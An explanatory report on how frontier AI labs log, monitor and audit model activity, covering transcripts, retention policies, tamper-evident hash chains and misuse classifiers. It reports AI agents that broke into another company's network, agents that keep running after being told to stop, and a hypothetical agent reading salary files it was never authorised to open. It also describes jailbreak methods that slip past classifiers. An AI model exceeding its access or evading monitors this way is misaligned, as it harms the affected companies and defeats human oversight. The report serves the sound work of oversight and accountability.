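# Logging, monitoring and third-party audits at frontier AI labs

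## What do logging, monitoring and auditing mean at an AI lab?

Logging, monitoring and third-party auditing are ways of finding out what an AI model did, and whether the company that built it describes its behaviour accurately. Logging records events as they happen. Monitoring means reviewing that activity, usually with software, for anything that looks harmful or unauthorised. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks the company's claims and practices against evidence and a stated standard. Banks and computer security teams have done all of this for decades. Their use at AI companies drew wide attention in 2026, largely because agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) links the break-in to a wave of similar admissions.

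### Labs, models and users

A frontier lab is a company that develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should check such companies, counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. The labs that come up most often are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A firm that builds a travel-booking assistant on OpenAI's model doesn't control the model's basic behaviour, so it is not a frontier lab unless it significantly extends what the model can do.

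A model is a program that turns an input into an output. People use it as part of a larger system, with components such as a chat window and content filters. In a chat product, a person types into a website or app and reads the reply. Through a programming interface, or API, another company's software sends requests to the model and receives the answers, often with nobody looking at either. An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser, with little or no human oversight. A lab may sell a finished agent, or a customer may build one using the API. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week.

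Internal deployment is a lab's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer, starts from the expectation that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, since revised) names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that the labs appear to have used this way before release. The uses range from light help with office work to handing over whole jobs.

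A lab's internal version of a model can differ a good deal from the public version. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes outside customers' access as tiered, metered and logged, through an interface with limited permissions. Inside the lab, staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to other AI systems. The model itself may have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Customers complain when a public model misbehaves, and journalists and researchers look into it, but outsiders hear about an internal model's misbehavior only if the lab decides to tell them.

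### An agent that opens the wrong files

An ordinary coding task can show what logging, monitoring and auditing mean. Suppose an engineer at a lab tells an agent to fix an invoice-printing program that keeps failing one of its tests. The agent has a command line and works under the engineer's own account. It reads the program and finds the fault, but along the way it opens a folder of salary records that nobody authorised it to read. It then repairs the program and correctly reports that the test passes.

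A log is a stored record of events in a system, made as they happen. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a log as made up of entries, each with information about one event. In the example, when the agent opens the salary folder, the file server adds an entry with the time, the account and the name of the file. Because the agent was using the engineer's account, this entry looks just like one the engineer would have left. It shows little more than that someone or something opened the file.

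Much of the rest is in the transcript, the log of one model run. It contains the instructions, the reasoning, the tool calls (the commands the agent issued), their results and the answers. Someone who reads only the agent's last message learns that the test passes but misses the command that opened the folder, which is in the transcript. A record of final answers may therefore be enough for a simple chatbot, but it isn't enough for an agent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on how to report security incidents involving agents, also distinguishes agents, whose behavior develops over a series of steps, from other AI systems, which mostly handle a task in one or a few exchanges.

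The transcript includes the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it acts or answers. It can help explain why the model ran a command. If the text just before the command reads "the missing test data may be in this folder", the model was probably just searching clumsily. If it reads "this folder is off limits, but nobody will check", the lab has a more serious problem. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues claim only that the steps in a chain of thought can indicate how a model arrived at its answer, which is much weaker than proof.

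Nobody can read every transcript, so labs use monitors. A monitor is a program, often itself a model, that reads activity and flags what looks harmful or unauthorised. Here it might compare the task, which concerns invoices, with the command, which concerns salaries, and pass the run to a member of staff. The flag could be a false alarm, for example if the engineer had told the agent an hour earlier that it could look in that folder.

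An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The lab could build a copy of the situation, with a broken program and a folder of fake salary records, run the agent two hundred times and count how often it opens the folder. From the count, the lab can tell whether the agent does this regularly or only rarely, which it can't tell from the original transcript. But the result comes from a copy, and Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), considers it very difficult to make sure that results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so an agent might leave the fake folder alone and still open the real one.

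An incident investigation tries to reconstruct a known event. The investigators would want to know which files the agent opened, whether anything left the company, why the permissions allowed it and whether other runs had done the same thing without anyone noticing. For most of this they depend on records that somebody decided to keep before the incident. They may well read, months later, the same log that the monitor read within minutes. Scarfone and Souppaya list both spotting violations shortly after they occur and later forensic analysis as uses of logs.

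A third-party audit usually begins with a claim the lab has made. For example, a lab might announce that it monitors all its internal agents and that a person looks at every flag within a day. An auditor would ask for the list of all runs and compare it with the list of runs the monitor read, then draw a sample of flags and check how long each one waited. That sample might or might not include the salary folder. The auditor is trying to establish whether the lab does what it has announced, and whether that is good enough by some standard other than the lab's own opinion.

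Brundage and colleagues distinguish several terms that are easily confused. To verify is to confirm that a specific claim is true, for instance that the monitor read every run last month. To evaluate is to measure or characterise something, for instance how many bad runs the monitor catches. An assessment involves one or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment. They also grade audits by assurance level, meaning how much confidence the findings deserve. Public documents use these terms more loosely. In a voluntary document signed at the White House in September 2026, six technology companies promised, as NPR quotes it, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A lab could keep that promise by having outsiders test a model, even if nobody outside ever looked at the lab's logs.

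### Who does the checking

The word "audit" does not reveal who carried it out, since companies conduct internal audits as well. Yet a great deal depends on that.

The team that ran the agent can check its own work. It knows the system best and can fix faults quickly, but it also has the strongest reasons to conclude that little went wrong. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest at the labs, which want to release capable models quickly but must also judge whether those models are too risky to release. They warn of pressure on safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early, and of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves.

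Another team in the same company can do it instead, such as a security group that had no part in the invoice project. Its members are somewhat independent of the project and can still see nearly everything. But they work for the same executives as the first team, and a missed release date hurts the company that employs them both.

Outsiders have the most distance from a lab and usually the least access to it. They cannot rely only on what the lab publishes, because labs have some good reasons to withhold information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that certain details would help malicious actors and that others, such as information about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the material to outside evaluators and have them publish evidence and conclusions.

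Internal and external checks can build on one another, as they did for a report Anthropic produced in February 2026 on the risks of its models. The report had a section on what might happen if the models automated research and development. Anthropic reviewed the report internally, and METR, a nonprofit assessor, then reviewed the section. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR's evidence included a version of the report with five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic's replies to more than two dozen questions. Unlike readers of the public report, METR could therefore see what the company's own reviewers thought of the argument and ask about points that neither the report nor the internal review settled.

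A handful of organisations do most of this outside work or shape how others do it:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models; its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.
- Apollo Research evaluates models for safety risks, and its task at OpenAI, as ITPro reports it, is to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.
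- Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that has agreed to look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.
- AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) is a think tank that works on how to make auditing effective and universal; its co-founder Miles Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI* (2026), writes that it plans pilot audits but does not aim to be a regular auditor.
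- The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests models before release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is its American counterpart, and tests by the two have turned up safety issues that labs then fixed before release, as Brundage and colleagues note.

### What it takes to hold a lab to account

Anthropic writes that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions when it explains why it gives evaluators access. People use the word "accountability" for almost any kind of good conduct. Mark Bovens gives it a narrower sense that is easier to test in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. In his definition, one party is obliged to explain and justify what it did, another can question the explanation and pass judgement on it, and the first party may face consequences.

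In the salary folder case, the lab owes the explanation, and the agent cannot do so in its place. The agent's chain of thought may be good evidence, but the actors in Bovens's definition are people and organisations, who can lose money, office or reputation.

Logs and transcripts support the first part, the explanation. Without them, the lab could report little more than that the test passes. A monitor helps earlier, by alerting staff that there is something to explain. An incident investigation turns the records into an account of what happened. That account is still the lab's own explanation if its staff investigate, but outsiders who investigate with access to the records themselves are already testing what the lab has told them.

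Evaluations and third-party audits also help with the testing. If a lab claims that the agent's detour was a freak event, an outsider can run the same agent two hundred times to see whether that is plausible. An auditor can check whether the monitor was running that week. An internal review also helps, but it is a weaker test because the reviewers and the people they question have the same boss.

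Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability but not as sufficient for it, because a report addressed to the general public may not reach anyone in particular who will examine it. He allows for obligations that an organisation takes on itself, such as voluntary audits, so labs that invite assessors without a legal duty to do so could qualify. But he excludes actors who are free to give whatever account they like, and a lab comes close to this if it can choose the auditor's questions or end the arrangement when the answers become awkward.

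None of these practices imposes consequences, but that need not be a defect, because one body can examine and another can penalise. Bovens points to ombudsmen and public audit offices, which expose waste and mismanagement but usually cannot enforce their recommendations, and leave it to parliament to pressure the minister. A penalty also does not have to follow every time, as long as it could. METR and Transluce cannot fine a lab or stop a release, but they can publish findings that a customer, a regulator or a court may act on. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" at the company.

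## What do labs record when a model runs, and can the records be trusted?

An outsider questioning a lab about the salary folder would start with the transcript. A good transcript lets them follow what the agent did from the engineer's request to its last message without taking anyone's word for it, so it has to contain more than the conversation.

### The record of one run

The record starts with an account, in this case the engineer's. If a customer's program had sent the request through the API, the record would show an API key instead, a kind of long password that identifies the customer. This field shows whose authority the agent was using, but the account or key may have been stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse of AI models involved business customers' stolen credentials. Such theft is hard to detect without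 watching the traffic for abnormal behaviour.

The record should also include the exact model version. OpenAI offers its API customers dated snapshots of its models, such as one of GPT-5.4 from 5 March 2026. If the transcript listed only "GPT-5.4", somebody who reran the task two hundred times could be testing a different model from the one that opened the folder. Tools change too, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* includes their versions in a full description of an agent, along with the agent's memory, code and connections to other agents.

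The instructions include the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's request), the request itself, and any notes the agent saved in an earlier run and read again. If the engineer did tell the agent an hour earlier that it could look in the salary folder, that message should appear here. An authorised search would look like a breach if the transcript began after that message.

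The chain of thought can be the longest part of the record. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites Shavit and colleagues' suggestion that chains of thought are growing as agents produce thousands of words per action. Across thousands of runs, an investigator can search that much text but can't read it all, so the shorter list of tool calls is often the better place to start.

A log needs to show each tool call next to its result. A command to open a salary folder might have failed with "permission denied", or it might have returned two hundred rows of names and salaries. In the second case, the data entered the model's context, and the agent could have copied it into any later command or message.

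Permissions are easy to leave out because they are usually stored in another system and change over time. An investigator needs to know what the agent could open on the day of the incident, not what it can open now. In the salary folder example, a record of the permissions would point to a simple fix, giving the agent an account with less access than the engineer's.

Timestamps show the order of events and, if the clocks agree, let auditors match them with the logs of other machines. They also show how long staff took to look at a flag. The last field is the monitor's score, for instance 0.82 on a scale where anything above 0.7 goes to staff. Without the score, an auditor who finds a bad run months later can't tell whether the monitor missed it or flagged it and staff did nothing.

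The labs list fewer items than this when they describe their logs of customers' traffic. OpenAI's logs for detecting abuse may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as the outputs of its classifiers (programs that sort content into harmful and harmless). Google lists prompts, any context supplied with them, and outputs. OpenAI also deletes the files in an agent's container, a temporary computer that OpenAI hosts for it, once the container expires. A script that the agent wrote and ran there would then survive only if its text also appeared in the transcript.

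### Logs from the machines around the agent

The software that runs the agent writes the transcript, and it can record only what passes through it. If the agent launches a script that contacts forty websites over the next hour, the transcript will show only the command that launched the script and whatever the script printed, which may be nothing.

Other machines also keep logs. Network logs show which addresses a computer contacted, when, and how much data it sent. Credential logs show which password or key opened which system and whether someone created a new credential. Storage logs show which account read, changed or deleted a file. These infrastructure logs don't contain the agent's reasoning.

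Investigators compare server logs with transcripts to find mismatches. If the file server logged access to the salary folder at 14:03 but no transcript contains a matching command, the engineer or a script may have opened the folder, or somebody may have run an agent without recording it. If the agent says in the transcript that it deleted its copy of the salary file but the storage log shows no deletion, the copy is probably still there.

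A cybersecurity monitoring tool gave OpenAI its first warning before the Hugging Face break-in. It alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

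Victims of an attack have logs too. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events after the attack. From these it worked out that the intrusion began with a malicious dataset and that an autonomous agent system was responsible. It did not know which model powered the agents, and this became public only when OpenAI said the models were its own.

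Comparing the two sets of logs is of little use if the agent can edit both. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* draws the lesson that security controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another, and the same reasoning applies to records. A network log on a machine that the agent controls is hardly independent evidence of what the agent did.

### How long the labs keep customers' records

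All of this assumes that the records still exist. OpenAI publishes its retention terms on a page for API developers. Anthropic publishes its terms in *How long do you store my organization's data?* and those for its most capable models in *Covered Models*. Google has one set of terms for the Gemini API, in *Abuse monitoring*, and another for companies that use Gemini through Google Cloud, in *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

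| Service | Normal period | Flagged content | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm | With OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic API, most models | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 | By agreement |
| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | At least 30 days | Longer during a safety investigation | Temporary option for some Fable customers |
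| Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period | Through Google Cloud instead |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | No routine abuse log | Prompts up to 90 days | Customer must change several settings |

These periods apply to records that the labs keep to detect abuse. Products may store data for other reasons, such as letting a customer resume a conversation, and those copies can last until the customer deletes them.

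Unlike the rest, Google Cloud may log a customer's prompts to most of its own models only after a classifier has detected something suspicious, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. This protects privacy well, but Google keeps no abuse log of whatever the classifier misses, so nobody can check it later with a better classifier. For the most capable models of other companies, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google Cloud by default logs every prompt and response and keeps them for up to 30 days.

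Anthropic keeps classifier scores for so long that, five years after a flagged conversation, it may still have the score but no longer the text. It could then count how often its classifiers had flagged conversations, but it couldn't check whether the flags were correct.

Zero retention is a contract or setting under which the provider doesn't store prompts and responses after handling a request. OpenAI's interface for hosted agents is not eligible and stores data until the customer deletes it. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI staff may then read whatever its classifiers flag.

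On Google Cloud, a customer has to check data retention feature by feature. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says that the Deep Research agent stores prompts and session data for seven days and that customers can't switch this off. Even for OpenAI models with approved zero retention, Google Cloud still records response times and token counts (a measure of how much text went in and out). These figures show that a run took place, but not what anyone asked.

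Consumer accounts have different terms. Anthropic deletes a chat from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it. If the user lets the company train on their chats, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows it to keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's zero-retention option never applied to ordinary ChatGPT plans.

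### Privacy against safety

Customers have good reasons to want labs to keep little of their data. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged material, and a drug company's may contain safety reports that only certain trained people may read. Customers told Anthropic that when a new company stores their data, they also have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes a similar case for customers with financial records, health data and unpublished research. A lab that insists on retention may also lose business. In a report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic acknowledged this risk and thought it would be greater if competitors didn't follow.

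The safety argument for keeping records is that some misuse can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. One variation might pass for an odd question, and a monitoring system can detect the pattern of hundreds in an afternoon only if it still has the earlier requests. Espionage and extortion campaigns can likewise spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models in June 2026.

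OpenAI defends zero retention but accepts most of this argument. It agrees that serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, and adds the example of an agent that continues after someone has told it to stop. The two companies disagree more about who should hold the text while a system reviews past activity than about whether that review is necessary.

By late 2026 the labs' approaches had become similar. In November Anthropic began releasing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers still keep 30 days of prompts and responses from Mythos and Fable models but can store them in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Metz reports that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, scans this data from time to time for about 15 minutes. If it finds something, the customer gets an alert with details of the transcript, and Anthropic gets an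 alert without access to the data. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, reports the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI and leaves the content with the customer. Google also keeps the logs for one version of its Gemini 4 Argon model in the customer's environment.

This works well when the customer is the victim, for example when a thief has stolen its API key, but less well when the customer is the culprit, because the culprit then holds the only readable copy of the evidence. The lab might suspend the account because of the alert, but it would struggle to show an investigator how the account had been used.

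Thirty days is also short for an investigation, whoever holds the data. OpenAI published its technical account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, two months after the alert of 27 June. If its records of that day had a 30-day limit, they would have expired on 27 July. The customer terms don't govern those records, because they came from OpenAI's own agents. A lab also has far less reason to delete such records, since they contain no customer's secrets. But a customer's agent could cause a similar incident, and an outsider might not notice it until more than 30 days later.

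### What never reaches the lab

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. The developer doesn't receive the prompts sent to that copy, so it has nothing to log. Whoever runs the copy controls any logging and can switch it off.

Labs can only partly record what an agent does on a customer's own machine. Many coding agents use a model in a data centre but run their commands on the customer's computer. The lab's server receives the command that the model wrote and the result that the customer's software sent back, but it can't observe the command running. If the software ran something else or shortened the result, the lab's transcript would accurately record the messages but not what happened on the computer. Data that an agent sends to another company's tool falls under that company's retention rules, as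 OpenAI warns its customers. The customer may not have a fuller record either. On Google Cloud, for example, the feature that saves requests and responses to the customer's own database is off by default.

Labs can also have gaps in their records of internal use. For example, a researcher might write a short program that calls an unreleased model directly because the company's standard agent software is too slow for an experiment. If the standard software is what saves transcripts, the experiment will have none, though computing and network logs may still show that a model was running. So a lab that claims to log all its internal agents has to show how it would notice the ones that bypass the standard software.

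### Protecting records from later changes

Since the invoice agent works under the engineer's account, it can delete any transcripts that the engineer can. The usual defence is append-only storage, which allows new entries but blocks changes and deletions for a set period. This helps only if the agent can't get administrator access to the storage system, so the lab should send each record to a separate machine, under separate credentials, as soon as the event happens.

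Labs also need to limit what their own staff can do with these records. Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to read the conversations it retains from Mythos-class models, and it records each access in a log that reviewers can't suppress or modify. Anthropic calls this log tamper-proof, but an auditor would still want to know who administers the logging system, since those people might be able to suppress or modify entries.

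A hash chain makes changes detectable even to someone who doesn't trust the administrators. A hash function, H, turns an input of any length into a short code of fixed length, and the same input always gives the same code. In a chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is its hash, and ‖ means the two items are joined end to end. The chain begins with an agreed starting value, h_0.

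A toy version is easy to calculate by hand. Each event has a two-digit number: 11 for opening the invoice program, 52 for opening the salary folder and 30 for running the test. Each hash is the remainder after writing the previous hash in front of the record and dividing by 97. Starting from 0, the first record gives a hash of 11. The second gives 1152, which leaves 85. The third gives 8530, which leaves 91. Suppose somebody then changes the second record from 52 to 12, the number for opening a harmless folder of test data.

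| Record | Original | Hash | Altered | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 52 | 85 | 12 | 45 |
| 3 | 30 | 91 | 30 | 68 |

If a forger changes a record but leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recalculates the chain will get 45 where the file has 85. A forger who controls the whole file can also replace 85 with 45 and 91 with 68, which makes the file consistent again. The change can then be detected only if someone beyond the forger's reach, such as an auditor, wrote down 91 beforehand. That copy doesn't protect records after the third, so a lab would have to hand over new hashes regularly, perhaps every hour.

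The toy function is far too weak for real use, because the forger could also change the third record to 53 and make the chain end in 91 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different input with the same hash.

Even a perfect chain can't show that the log is complete. If the logger had been off while the agent was in the salary folder, the chain would contain only records 11 and 30 and end in 63, and every check would succeed. A chain also can't show that a record was true when the system wrote it. If the agent can write its own log entries and enters 12 when it actually opened the salary folder, the chain will preserve the false entry.

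Detecting either problem requires evidence from a separate source. The file server's log could expose the false entry. To find missing runs, an auditor could compare the transcripts with billing data. If the company's machines processed ten million tokens in a day and the transcripts account for only nine million, some activity went unrecorded.

Hashes could also ease the conflict over retention. A customer could keep the text while the lab kept the hashes, and the lab would then notice if the customer later produced an edited transcript. But the customer could still delete the text, and the lab couldn't recover it from the hashes.

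### Proposals for identifiers and activity logs

Researchers proposed better records of agents before the incidents of 2026. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier indicates whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which agent. Unlike a watermark, which marks only generated text, images or audio, an identifier also covers what an agent does through tools and outside services. With an identifier, the file server's entry for the salary folder could have shown the agent as well as the engineer's account.

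Chan and colleagues want activity logs to record how agents interact with each other, how an agent uses outside tools, and effects that are delayed or spread out. They outline versions that vary in how informative and intrusive they are, and discuss the implications for privacy and the concentration of power. The worry about power is understandable, because a company that held most agents' logs would know a great deal about other people's business.

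*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support standards of this kind, including identifiers that show which developer is accountable. It notes that researchers have protected privacy by giving agents test tasks instead of reading real users' logs, though an agent may behave differently in a test. *Governing AI Agents* gives a fairly hopeful account of what logs could do, because developers can design agents to record their own activities in detail, which human agents don't do. But it describes visibility as still limited, partly because agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

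*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. In the salary case, the activity log would show the command. The system's change log might show that someone had updated the agent the day before. Information about the search tool might show that it searches neighbouring folders by default, which would raise questions about the tool's design. The paper proposes that developers and deployers either include such material in incident reports or retain it for investigators who ask. Under the second option, automatic deletion after 30 days could destroy the material before an investigator asks for it.

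Parts of these proposals have since appeared in products. *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google Cloud had made Agent Identity, Agent Registry and Agent Observability generally available by the end of July 2026, for businesses that build agents on its platform. A company can use an identity system like this to tell its own agents apart, but Hugging Face would have needed one that worked between companies. An agent that is breaking in also has little reason to identify itself, so an identifier would help in that case only if the network attached it and the agent couldn't remove it.

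The 30-day rules for the most capable models partly cover activity logs. They preserve prompts and outputs, but they don't require anyone to keep the change logs and tool information that Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan ask for. As more customers store their own logs, investigators will increasingly have to request them from customers rather than from the lab.

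## How do labs detect misuse by customers?

Labs rely mostly on software to detect misuse by customers. Classifiers check each request and answer, a slower and more accurate classifier rechecks the suspicious ones, and other systems look for patterns in each account's activity. The software can block an answer on its own. Staff investigate the more serious cases and may ban the account or contact the authorities.

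### Classifiers that check each request

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system for handling customer questions such as how to make a toxic gas. One classifier checked the question and another checked the chatbot's answer. The system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

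*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers could get past separate checks on questions and answers by scattering a harmful question across harmless text, or by getting the model to answer in code words that look innocent without the question. The researchers therefore built a classifier that checks the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. Testers who tried to get past it found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but it cost about 50% more to run.

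To reduce the compute needed, they first run a linear probe, which adds almost none. The probe is a simple formula that turns the numbers a model computes internally as it writes into a score for harmfulness. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier built from a small language model also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on real Claude traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. OpenAI also uses two stages, as Cunningham and colleagues note, but its first stage checks only the topic, such as whether a text relates to biology.

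Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, and no single trick got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. These are good results, but they cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't show how well Anthropic detects fraud or hacking. The 0.05% figure counts every flag, right or wrong, and doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through.

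### The base-rate problem

Because serious misuse is rare, most of the conversations that even a good monitor flags are harmless. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations are harmful. A monitor that flags 90% of harmful conversations (its recall) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate) would flag 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct:

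precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of conversations that are harmful (0.00001), r is the recall (0.9) and f is the false-positive rate (0.001). The result is about 0.9%, so fewer than one in every hundred conversations that staff opened would be harmful.

Suppose a second check with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate examines only the flagged conversations, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's.

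| | After the first check | After the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 90 | 81 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 19 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 45% |

If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, the second check reduces the work from about 840 hours to 15, but the lab misses nine more cases. That trade-off makes sense for spam, but a lab looking for people who want help with a biological weapon might prefer to spend the 840 hours.

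The gain also depends heavily on the two classifiers making independent errors. Classifiers with similar training may well flag the same harmless conversations. If the second check repeated 10% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 1,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 7.5%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers, which suggests that the probe and the classifier detect different things. But they measured this on attempted attacks, so it is better evidence about missed attacks than about false alarms on ordinary conversations.

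Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% would produce 5,000 flags in 10 million queries. If only 100 of the 10 million queries were harmful and the system flagged all of them, 98% of the flags would still be mistakes.

### From a flagged request to a banned account

A lab can detect misuse more reliably by reviewing an account's full history. In the example, the two checks together miss 19% of harmful conversations. If the errors are again independent, someone who has three such conversations would escape detection in all of them only 0.7% of the time. The errors often aren't independent, because an attacker who has found a trick that works will use it again. An innocent customer with an unusual hobby can likewise set off the same false alarm repeatedly. The method also needs older conversations, which the lab may already have deleted.

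Anthropic has built a score to help detect misuse by customers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) rates an account from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, 35 for how much the model could help, and 30 for the actual or potential damage. The paper applies the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The number of attack techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk (0.27). A request for help with moving through a network that the attacker had already broken into was a much better indicator of risk.

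The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they concede that better detection may explain part of the increase. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught.

Anthropic's investigations can start with leads from classifiers, its enforcement team, intelligence partners or public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Investigators then work out what the person was doing and, if the evidence allows, who they are, before the company bans the accounts.

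Cyber requests are hard to judge because a security tester and an attacker may ask for the same program. On its most capable models, Anthropic automatically blocks requests for clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware. It sends riskier requests that could help either attackers or defenders through a verification programme, so that defenders can keep working. Anthropic says in its threat reports that it shares intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company.

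### Clio and patterns across conversations

Classifiers find the kinds of misuse they were trained to find, so Anthropic built Clio to find other kinds. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system takes a large sample of conversations and has a model write a short description of each, such as what the user asked for. The system converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and uses these to sort the descriptions into clusters. A model then gives each cluster a title and a summary, and groups the clusters under broader headings. Staff can browse the clusters without reading the conversations.

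Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model leaves private details out of the descriptions, and then out of the cluster summaries. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. Finally, another model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information. An audit based on 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final clusters. In a separate test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Running it costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

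When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, however, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and staff can trace results back to individual accounts, which they must do to ban an account. The privacy of these searches then depends mostly on Anthropic's rules about who may see the results, which limit access to a small number of authorised staff.

One such search turned up a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, from many accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues write that Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically based on Clio's clusters, because a cluster may include innocent users.

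Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its classifiers. For each cluster, the researchers compared how often the classifiers flagged conversations with how worrying another Claude model rated them. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of the fighting strength of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The researchers treated the other model's ratings as correct, so this method would not reveal errors that both systems make.

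Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it doesn't help detect a single case of extreme misuse. It could also easily miss the 100 harmful conversations in the earlier example if they came from 100 unrelated people. The researchers acknowledge that finding no suspicious cluster doesn't prove there was no misuse.

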